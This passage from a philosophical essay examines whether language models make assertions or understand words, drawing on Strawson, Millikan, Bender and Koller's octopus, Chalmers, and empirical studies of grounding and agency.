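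They could also concede that understanding requires experience but deny that meaning requires understanding. Strawson says the Bs might have arisen by chance or through some odd process of evolution, and treats these possibilities alike. For Millikan the difference would be crucial, because Bs that had just arisen by chance would have no selected functions. If evolved Bs kept producing "Jack" because it had led earlier Bs to the right person, the sound could refer to Jack although no B had ever experienced anything.

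Strawson would probably reply that this isn't linguistic meaning. He remarks that if tree rings represent a tree's age, representation is everywhere, down to the smallest particle. He doesn't dispute this, but sets it aside because he is concerned only with the kind of representation that words have. But tree rings, like measles spots, have what Grice called natural meaning, which can't be false. An alarm from a B that had evolved could be false, for example if it emitted "Jack is drowning" and the others ran to the bridge while Jack was asleep in bed.

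## Whether language models say anything

People ask a chatbot whether they will need an umbrella and act on the answer, much as Strawson's Bs run to the bridge when one of them emits an alarm. The answer is useful, but it is doubtful whether the chatbot understands it. Whether the chatbot has *said* anything depends on what saying requires. On the least demanding view, producing words of a language is enough for a thin kind of saying, while on the most demanding view, a speaker has to respect the person it is talking to.

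### Predicting text and answering questions

A base model works on text that a program has split into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. It computes a score for every piece that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which image classifiers also use. The program picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the piece that came next in a huge collection of writing. Truth affects this training only as far as it affects what people write. If the text so far is half of a quiz in which a contestant gets everything wrong, the model should give a high probability to another wrong answer.

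Fine-tuning changes which continuations are likely. In a common method, people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred answers more probable. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model. The best a model can do under the usual penalty is to give each answer the probability

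base probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ (sum of the same product over all possible answers)

where β sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose that, when someone asks how much of the brain people use, a base model gives the mythical answer of a tenth 80% of the time and the correct answer 20% of the time. If the correct answer earns a reward of 1, the myth earns 0 and β is 0.5, the products are 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The correct answer's probability rises to about 0.65. The fine-tuned model still gets its sentences from the base model, but the correct one is now more likely partly because people judged it correct.

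### Producing words of a language

In the most minimal sense, to say something is to perform what Austin called a phatic act, which is producing words as words of a language. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues that language models do at least this. A person could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" (the dog barks) without understanding it, and the words would keep their Swahili meanings as long as the utterance was sensitive to the sentence's grammar, such as its having a noun and a verb. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar didn't affect where it fell. Language models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green counts their outputs as real words with their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether models understand the words or assert anything with them.

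In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", partly because the models produce text without intending to communicate. Green replies that they confuse what a speaker means with what words mean. "Crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk, even when the person using it doesn't know the word's meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the outputs have even this kind of meaning. They argue that a model's outputs can have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention are present, and that a model can't plausibly have them. Green's Swahili example doesn't refute this argument, because a person who utters a Swahili sentence presumably intends to speak Swahili. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this intention, not sensitivity to grammar, distinguishes Green from the dust.

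Jumbly Grindrod avoids this problem in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). He argues that a model could fail every plausible test for having thoughts about the world and still produce meaningful text, because words get their meaning from a language that already exists. He applies Millikan's theory of what words are for. A model outputs "rain" where it does because people wrote "rain" in similar places, so the model's word is another copy with the same function, and it doesn't need a new intention behind it to have that function.

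One could object that a base model is like the parrot that says "red" to get nuts, since training favours whatever predicts text, whether or not anyone learns about rain from the word "rain". But people wrote "rain" as often as they did because it was useful to them, so its usefulness still helps to explain why the model produces it. Railway announcements also support Grindrod's view. Software assembles "The train to Leeds is fourteen minutes late" from recorded words, and passengers understand the sentence although nobody intended it. If the designers' general intention to inform passengers is enough to give that sentence its meaning, a similar intention among a chatbot's designers should be enough to give its sentences meaning.

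Strawson's cases don't settle the question, because a chatbot's sentence falls somewhere between his recorded reading and his star that happens to spell *King Lear*. Millions of people who understood "rain" helped produce it, although perhaps nobody had understood that particular sentence before.

Inherited meaning doesn't always determine what a sentence says. Green points out that "The metal is not warm enough" says one thing about a plate of food and another about ironwork, and that people usually know which is meant from what the speaker is trying to do. He doesn't expect models to settle this themselves, because that would mean crediting them with goals, but he thinks their readers often can. The speaker's purpose matters much less for "It is raining."

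### A function and something to lose

A model that produces the words "It is raining" may not have asserted that it is raining, any more than a person who says the same words to test a microphone has. According to *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025), an asserter's outputs must have descriptive functions, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it.

Butlin and Viebahn think that base models fail the first requirement. Training gives a base model's output the function of being a probable continuation, so the wrong answer in the quiz is a success. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for keeping to what their sources support, may pass. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative often enough, so truth also helps explain why these systems exist. This counts against the objection that,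 because the people who compare answers can reward a falsehood they believe, the function of these models is only to please them.

The requirement about sanctions has three parts. Others must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and fine-tuning arguably makes a model sensitive to their assessments. Butlin and Viebahn think current models fail only the last part. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints, but nothing is bad for it, and it seems absurd to say that it asserts the temperature. The linguist Schlangen (2025) similarly thinks that commitments can't exist unless breaking them can have consequences,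 even if only mild annoyance.

This requirement is plausible for assertion as a social practice, but it doesn't quite require agency. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it. If a rooted being enjoyed the farmers' company and felt lonely when they stopped trusting its bark, losing their trust would be bad for it. If their corrections also changed its later labels, it would meet all three conditions on sanctions without doing anything on purpose.

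A fine-tuned model may be in nearly the opposite position. If it was trained by reinforcement learning on whole answers, it seems to pass Butlin's earlier test for goals in a small way, because the words it has already produced affect which later words will earn a reward. But the model could have the goal of producing answers that people prefer and be no worse off when they stop believing it, just as a chess program can have the goal of winning and be no worse off when it loses.

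### Knowing what a hearer thinks

Grice's speaker intends to change what the hearer believes, and so must have some grasp of beliefs. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that language models have no such grasp:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind, which is what people use to work out each other's mental states, is a causal theory.
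3. So language models lack a theory of mind.
4. Without one, they can't form the intentions about mental states that speech acts require.
5. So they can't perform speech acts.

The second premise is reasonable, since knowing about minds largely means knowing causal facts, such as that seeing rain makes people believe it is raining. To support the first premise, Tiehen draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes noticing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer goes with rain, but forcing its needle down doesn't make it rain, and it may not be possible to learn this from a record of barometer readings and weather.

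The first premise is the weakest. A model's training text includes many reports of interventions and their results, for example that someone turned off the sprinkler and the path dried. A person who has never touched a sprinkler can learn from such a report what turning one off would do. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only which words tend to follow such reports, but this would be a general doubt about whether models understand text, and the argument would no longer depend on anything specific to causation.

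The fourth premise is also open to question. Williams and Bayne suspect that even ordinary adult conversation doesn't require intentions about mental states, since people often rely on cruder ways of keeping track of what others know. They do accept that the models of the time reasoned unreliably about minds and often failed when researchers made small changes to a familiar test.

### Being the kind of thing that can act

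Reto Gubelmann's 2024 argument bears most directly on agency. He holds that using language, apart from some marginal uses, is acting, and that acting requires intentions. In his view, only autonomous organisms have intentions, and language models are mechanisms whose purposes come from outside them, so they don't use language. He takes the contrast between organisms and mechanisms from Kant, who observed that the parts of a living thing produce and maintain one another, unlike the wheels of a watch.

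Much depends on the claim that only organisms have intentions. Fulda similarly denied that a thermostat's goal is its own, because its designers set that goal. But organisms did not choose their basic goals either, since natural selection gave them hunger and fear. A goal may count as a system's own if it now controls the system's behaviour, in which case a mechanism could in principle have goals of its own. Gubelmann himself thinks present models may be a small first step towards non-biological organisms, which might one day act.

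Strawson's As also cast doubt on the claim that using language is acting, because they understand their sentences and inform each other without ever choosing to speak. This use of language is marginal in human life, as Gubelmann might object, but it is the only use the As have. Gubelmann's conclusion is stronger for assertion. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not reflect what one believes, and the As never decide to say anything.

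### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doesn't rely on claims about whether models have beliefs or intentions. A defender of chatbots could admit that they lack both and say that they still pass on knowledge just as people do, by "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that people pass on knowledge by cooperating. His argument, slightly condensed, is:

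1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to what the hearer wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
4. That ability requires being able to speak cooperatively.
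5. So present language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise by appealing to what we owe each other. If one person in a joint activity is trying to get things right for another, the other ought to do the same, and otherwise is "mooching". Someone who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes the chatbot nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect in return. Since they don't, it has no such respect for them.

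But there could be another reason why we owe the chatbot nothing. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to something that can suffer when others treat it badly. A system might take its user's question fully into account, and we still couldn't wrong it because it has no feelings to hurt. Our owing it nothing would then show that it has no well-being, not that it fails to take the question into account. Almotahari would reply that anything that plays the role of respect must create the obligation. But that makes moral standing part of respect, which makes it less obvious that passing on knowledge requires respect.

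His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he reserves "assertion" for the kind of speech whose central examples pass on knowledge through cooperation, a definition that excludes what very young children say. He allows that models might pass on knowledge in another way, as reliable clocks or animal signals do.

Almotahari also questions whether language models understand language. He borrows Dummett's comparison of truth to winning at chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, wouldn't fully grasp what winning is. Similarly, he thinks understanding truth means knowing how to regulate one's assertions to say what is true. An injured violinist can know how to play a sonata without being able to play it, but only because the injury prevents her. A language model, by contrast, lacks something it would need to regulate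 its assertions in this way. If it therefore doesn't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, it is unclear how it could know what any sentence means.

This challenge is serious, but it depends on the chess comparison. The observers on Strawson's hill never regulate what they say, yet when a neighbour reports a cart and none comes, they can take the report to be false. They seem to understand truth as lifelong spectators of chess might understand winning, if they knew what the players were trying to do.

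### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne think that neither a plain yes nor a plain no is a satisfactory answer to whether chatbots make assertions. In favour of yes, they point out that some outputs function as descriptions, and that chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending. People also object to a false statement in an answer but not in a story they asked for, and a chatbot, unlike a clock, can defend a claim against a challenge or withdraw it. In favour of no, they list objections based on understanding, on belief and intention, on knowledge of other minds, and on the norms of assertion.

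Mallory (2023) proposes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that talking with a chatbot is make-believe and the chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children use as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this view makes a chatbot a better prop than a calculator but no closer to a real speaker.

Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is neither clearly asserting that she went to the zoo nor clearly failing to. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it too. Chatbots seem to partly understand many words, as blind people can partly understand "red". As evidence for something like belief, Williams and Bayne cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When Marks and Tegmark pushed the activity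 along such a direction, the models treated false statements as true. Eric Todd and colleagues found internal states that trigger tasks such as translating a word into Spanish. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states play part of the role of intentions.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, however, doubt that anything can be partly a promise or partly an assertion. A wedding rehearsal has nearly all the features of a wedding, but it does not make the couple even partly married. Similarly, if acting on purpose is essential to assertion, a chatbot that cannot do so would not be making even a partial assertion, however many of the other features were present.

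The comparison with toddlers also obscures a difference. A toddler knows little about the norms of assertion and may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, but she plainly wants to tell someone about her day. A chatbot can state the norms in detail and list the animals. Williams and Bayne recognise that toddlers and chatbots have different strengths, and don't claim that chatbots are closer to full assertion. But the toddler has much more of the purpose in speaking that is at issue here.

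### Who answers for what a chatbot says

A person who asserts something is responsible for it if it is false. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour, and who voices his request rather than her own.

Treating a machine's output as a person's assertion is most plausible when someone has agreed in advance to stand behind whatever it produces. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue fines for traffic offences and implicitly endorses each one. General chatbots are different, because nobody decides, or even sees, what a chatbot will tell a particular user. Butlin and Viebahn argue that someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion, while a spokesperson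 who chooses the words also makes assertions about what the other person thinks. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is unlike someone reading a script. Comparing it to a spokesperson doesn't help either, because a spokesperson needs all the abilities that a chatbot may lack.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that making the owner responsible still leaves a gap. When people speak, they take on commitments to each other, which fits Rumfitt's point that a hearer can complain *to* a speaker who was wrong. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong time for her train, the company can refund her ticket, but the company never told her anything. Löhr thinks the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

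Even if chatbots do not speak, users can, like the As, rely on true or false descriptions that nobody has vouched for, and the law can still hold the company liable for supplying a faulty source. A Canadian tribunal did something like this in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages, without having to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

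Other speech acts are harder than describing to separate from an agent. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can produce only rote apologies, because a real apology requires an agent with capacities they lack. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, takes a similar view of conversation in Jürgen Habermas's sense, because chatbots adapt their behaviour to their input but don't reflect on norms and change course in light of them. An apology fails if nobody is sorry, but the truth of "The train leaves at six" depends only on when the train leaves.

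### Rain that the speaker doesn't believe in

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it. G. E. Moore explained this by saying that a person who asserts something implies that they believe it. The oddness, known as Moore's paradox, disappears when someone only reads the sentence aloud. Researchers can therefore use the paradox to test whether a system takes account of what a speaker is doing as well as what the words mean.

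Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran such a test on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. For each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", they made a Moorean sentence ("..., but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("..., but that's okay") and a contradiction ("..., but it isn't"). They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and asked whether it made sense. They ran every model with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model produces working before its answer.

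Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the Moorean sentences made little difference, so the models had not just memorised a phrase. When the story had Robin read the first half from a worksheet in class and then add that she didn't believe it, the acceptance rate for the Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for the coherent sentences.

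Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these answers came from reasoning about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations that she might be in, which differed in the facts, her evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. In the speaker test, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In the listener test, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. If a listener works out the situation by thinking about the speaker, the two should fit together:

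probability of a situation given a sentence ∝ prior probability of the situation × probability that a speaker in it would say the sentence

If the last term is zero, the result is zero whatever the prior probability. So if a model's speaker ratings rule out the Moorean sentence in some situation, the model should also rule out that situation when it interprets the sentence as a listener.

Most of the models didn't do this. In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. As speakers, most of the Qwen models, the Gemma models and Haiku had her say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". As listeners, they accepted that sentence as something she might say in that situation. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and mode were consistent across all 12 situations. Reasoning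 made matters worse, raising the share of ruled-out situations that listeners wrongly accepted from between 2% and 34% across the families to between 27% and 58%.

The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of it, and models often applied a rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about Robin. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models might do better.

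The results give Tiehen some support, because the models correctly answered a question about a speaker's mind without consistently reasoning about her mind. They don't show that models can't reason this way. Many people who find Moore's sentence absurd couldn't explain why either, and we can't tell how unusual the models' inconsistency is unless someone asks people the same speaker and listener questions.

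The experiment shows even less about whether models are agents, because all its questions are about Robin's speech, not the model's own. The rooted being could learn that Moore's sentence sounds wrong by noticing that farmers never say it, and a toddler who would fail all these tests still speaks on purpose. Avoiding the sentence doesn't require a purpose either, since an A would never emit it sincerely unless the mechanism that voices its beliefs had broken down.

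A better test would look at the sentences a model itself produces. Marks and Tegmark's method of shifting a model's internal activity could show whether its statements depend on something like belief. If they do, the model would be more like an A. Showing that it asserts things in Bernard Williams's sense would also require evidence that it can withhold or misstate what it represents as true, and that it does so because of a goal of its own.

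## What predicting, perceiving and acting each add to a machine's understanding

A model trained only on text learns "rain" from other words. A model trained on both text and images also has photographs of rain in its training data. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, can check a weather station, postpone a delivery and read the reply. If purposeful action contributes something essential to describing, the agent should be able to use the sentence "It is raining" in some way that the other two can't.

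### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works while A only wants to chat. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only repeat something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

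Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between the set of expressions, E, and the set of communicative intentions that people can use them to evoke, I. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. They also recognise conventional meaning, which stays the same across an expression's uses and connects it to things outside language. The octopus has received many expressions but none of the intentions or things that go with them.

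The story's prediction about behaviour no longer holds for today's chatbots. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Unlike A and B's small talk, their training text includes survival guides and accounts of what people do with sticks. A sensible answer doesn't prove that a chatbot understands the question, but it does mean that this kind of emergency no longer identifies a system that has learned only from text.

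The rest of the argument depends on the definition of understanding. If understanding a sentence means recovering the speaker's intention, then Strawson's As never understand each other, because they have no such intentions. Anyone who thinks the As understand each other needs a different definition, and the obvious candidate is recovering the sentence's conventional meaning. On that definition, the octopus's difficulty is that it has never come across a coconut.

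The octopus's problem is a lack of perception. It has plenty of agency, since it cuts a cable and sets out to deceive someone, but it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The rooted being has no aims, yet it can pick out rain. If the octopus shows that words need a link to things, seeing a coconut might supply that link just as well as throwing one would.

### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

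A system with no link between words and things could still learn a great deal about how words relate to each other. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested this by giving models written descriptions of invented languages, without any examples, and asking them for stories or translations. They used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model with and without its reasoning mode, and collected 50 outputs from each for every task.

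One group of tasks tested whether the models merely repeat their prompts. Each prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. In one task, the model still had to write an ordinary English story. In another, it was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and had to write a story in that language. In GPT-4o's median output, the rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first case and 57% in the second. A model that only echoed its prompt should have used them about equally often in both.

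The translation tasks were harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and the other two tense endings also marked different tenses in each language. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. In a version that replaced letters with digits and punctuation, Qwen in its reasoning mode reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect score. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

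These results are good evidence that some models use the meaning of an instruction and don't just continue familiar patterns of letters. The evidence is weaker for Llama, the only base model in the group, which used the rare pairs about as little when told to use them as when the prompt only listed them. Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown some abstraction, but not that models understand as people do.

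The tests also don't answer Bender and Koller's point about coconuts. Changing a tense ending requires a grasp of how sentences are related, but a translator can replace the word for "cat" correctly without being able to recognise a cat, so the octopus in their thought experiment could pass the tests if it were clever enough.

### Thinkers that neither sense nor move

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether anything could think if it had never been able to sense. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says that his arguments work just as well if we add the capacity for bodily movement. His example is a pure thinker, a being with no senses and no mental imagery, which might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Slightly condensed, his argument is:

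1. If something seems conceivable, it is possible unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise.
2. A pure thinker seems conceivable.
3. None of the reasons that philosophers have offered rules it out.
4. So a pure thinker is possible.

Most of the argument is in the third step. Some philosophers hold that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and others that all thinking consists partly of bodily action. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports these claims only for some concepts and some thinking. "Red" may depend on sight, but it is much less plausible that "two" does. And even if every human concept had a sensory basis, it wouldn't follow that every possible thinker's concepts must have one.

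A critic could object to the second step, because someone who pictures a computer producing proofs may only be assuming that it thinks. Chalmers himself describes his case as a quick overview that sets opponents a challenge.

He also says that a pure thinker could think about numbers, logic, causes and its own existence, but couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing", or think of a thing as "that one over there". It could think about water or Barack Obama only by description. Language would give it another way to do so. After receiving enough sentences about Obama, it could think about him as most of us do, through a chain of other people's words that leads back to him. Its grasp of "red" would still be partial, like that of someone who has read all about colour in a black and white room.

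So the words that are easiest for the rooted being are among the hardest for this thinker. It could pass on a report that the door is red, but it would be relying on whoever made the report.

Chalmers' case also leaves some agency in place. He calls judging and wondering mental acts, and he allows that arithmetic may require mental action. A being that sets out to prove a theorem has a goal, even if it has no body. If pure thinkers are possible, thought doesn't require bodily action. But a pure thinker of this kind still differs from the rooted being in its severe form, which can't set out to prove anything.

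### What pictures add

If the senses matter more to some words than to others, a model's understanding should vary in the same way. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with ratings of about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on 18 features, such as how exciting a word was, how much they experienced the thing by smell, and how much they used their hands or torso in experiencing it. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

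| Kind of feature | Example | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | How far do you experience it by smell? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | How far do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4's ratings improved on GPT-3.5's mostly for features related to vision. The strength of a feature's association with vision in people's ratings explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, and their developers have published little about their training, but the pattern is what one would expect if images helped.

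None of these models learned by moving a body, and they did worst on features that involve movement. That fits the view that understanding "kick" requires having kicked something. But as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, people may write less about which parts of the body they use, in which case a model trained on text would do badly even if understanding "kick" didn't depend on having kicked anything.

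A later experiment helps to separate these explanations. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. They then treated each word's ratings as a position in space and compared the distances between words. For example, people's ratings put "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses", and a model with a similar grasp of the words should do the same. For English words, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English ratings of movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

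The model did all this without moving anything, so a learner can pick up much of the human pattern without a body. But the model depended on raters who had bodies, as a network trained on captions depends on the people who wrote them. It may also have learned something fairly narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on questions and answers instead of ratings, its ratings improved much less.

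The models in these two studies are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the models to list whatever properties or situations came to mind, and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and verbal association. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. People mentioned feelings more often than the models did, and the models listed related words instead.

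The people in this experiment responded to German nouns, while the models received English translations, which complicates the comparison. But a second experiment with different words and categories found a similar gap, with a best score of 0.33 against 0.91.

So models can identify which words people connect with feelings, but they don't bring up those feelings unprompted as people do. This is a difference in how they use concepts, but not obviously a failure to describe, because responding to "justice" with "court" and "law" isn't saying anything false. The experiment also can't show whether the difference comes from having no body, no emotions or no purposes, since the models may lack all three.

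### Language as something living things do

Researchers in the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies, would object that all these tests treat language as a collection of words and rules. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that language is a way of acting, so even an enormous record of it leaves out something essential. They compare language to a river, since water taken out of a river is no longer the river.

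Birhane and McGann begin their argument with the living body, which is always in danger of falling apart. It survives through actions such as looking for food, which use up energy and create new needs. On the enactive view, agency is the continual managing of such tensions. Talking manages the tensions that arise between people doing something together, when one misunderstands the other or they start to pursue different aims. Language therefore requires a body, participation in a shared activity and precarity, which means having something at stake. Birhane and McGann think that language models have none of these; for example, nothing bad happens to ChatGPT if a conversation breaks down.

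Birhane and McGann illustrate this with "algospeak". On social media platforms where software hides posts about death or sex, people write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". They invent these substitutes because they badly want to keep discussing these subjects, and others understand because they share the situation. Birhane and McGann expect that a model could adopt such substitutes from a prompt but wouldn't invent them to keep a conversation going, because it feels no need to.

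Some of their other evidence about what chatbots lack is less persuasive. They note that people in conversation ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds, while chatbots rarely do, and that a 2023 study found more than 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. But developers could fine-tune a model to ask more questions and tell a wider range of jokes without giving it anything to lose.

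The main claim is plausible for conversation but less so for description. Two strangers in a lift may say "It's raining" to fill an awkward silence, but whether the sentence is true depends only on the weather. Birhane and McGann might answer that a bare report of rain isn't yet language. In their view, the simplest language is more like play with a baby who can't talk than like producing sentences. But anyone who thinks the rooted being can describe the rain will reject that starting point, and the enactive account gives them no independent reason to accept it.

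A being can have something at stake without having agency. A rooted being would, for example, if it felt lonely when the farmers stopped trusting it.

### Learners that act and learners that use recordings

AI agents now act for long stretches, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

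An agent doing such a task also describes things. For example, it may run a program, read the error message and report that a file is missing. This connects its word "file" to actual files, whereas the octopus had no such connection between the word "coconut" and coconuts. But a system that received only a log of another agent's work could make the same report. To find out whether acting improves description, we need to compare learners that act with learners that only receive recordings.

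Georg Ostrovski and colleagues made such a comparison in 2021, in a software version of the kitten carousel. One program learned to play Atari video games, and another learned from the same experience without choosing any of the moves. The passive program usually played much worse. It tended to overrate moves that were rare in the recordings, and it couldn't correct this by trying them. As with the kittens, though, the experiment tested control rather than perception, so a program that played badly might still have been able to tell a spaceship from a missile.

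Tianzhe Chu and colleagues came closer to testing description in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They showed a model pictures of four playing cards and had it combine the numbers to make 24, which required identifying the cards first. One copy of the model learned from recorded solutions. Another made its own attempts and was rewarded for correct ones. They trained both copies on black cards and tested them on red ones. The original model solved 23.6% of the red-card problems. Training on recorded solutions lowered this to 13.7%, while learning from its own attempts raised it to 41.2%, partly because the model became better at recognising the cards.

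This looks like good evidence that acting helps a learner describe what it sees, though the models trained on recordings may have done worse because of flaws in the recordings. Later in 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues reported in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that models trained on recorded solutions had often failed to adapt because the instructions in their training data never varied. When the researchers varied the instructions and added worked reasoning, models trained on recordings did about as well as those trained by trial and error on tasks that included a text version of the card game. They didn't test the red cards, so the advantage in recognising pictures may still come from the model's own attempts.

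Recordings can also prepare a system to act. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms with a record of how the arms had moved. The model could then direct arms in two other laboratories to pick up objects and put them down. It had learned the effects of movements from recordings of other robots, without having controlled an arm itself.

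### Having a goal and predicting someone who has one

An agent that keeps rebooking a delivery until the parcel arrives behaves as if it wanted the parcel to arrive. But a base model might produce the same steps because people who wanted parcels wrote its training text. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to illustrate the difference. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user gives up and has the chatbot generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. It never had a particular object in mind, and was producing what a player who did have one might say. (A model that writes the object down in hidden working before the game starts doesn't have this problem.)

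Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. In a simplified form, the measure is the average, over the system's choices, of

log2 [ probability of the choice if we assume the goal ÷ probability of the choice if we guess blindly ]

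Suppose a system chooses between two doors, one of which has a reward behind it, and picks the rewarded door 90% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives the two doors probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a blind guess gives each 0.5. The score is

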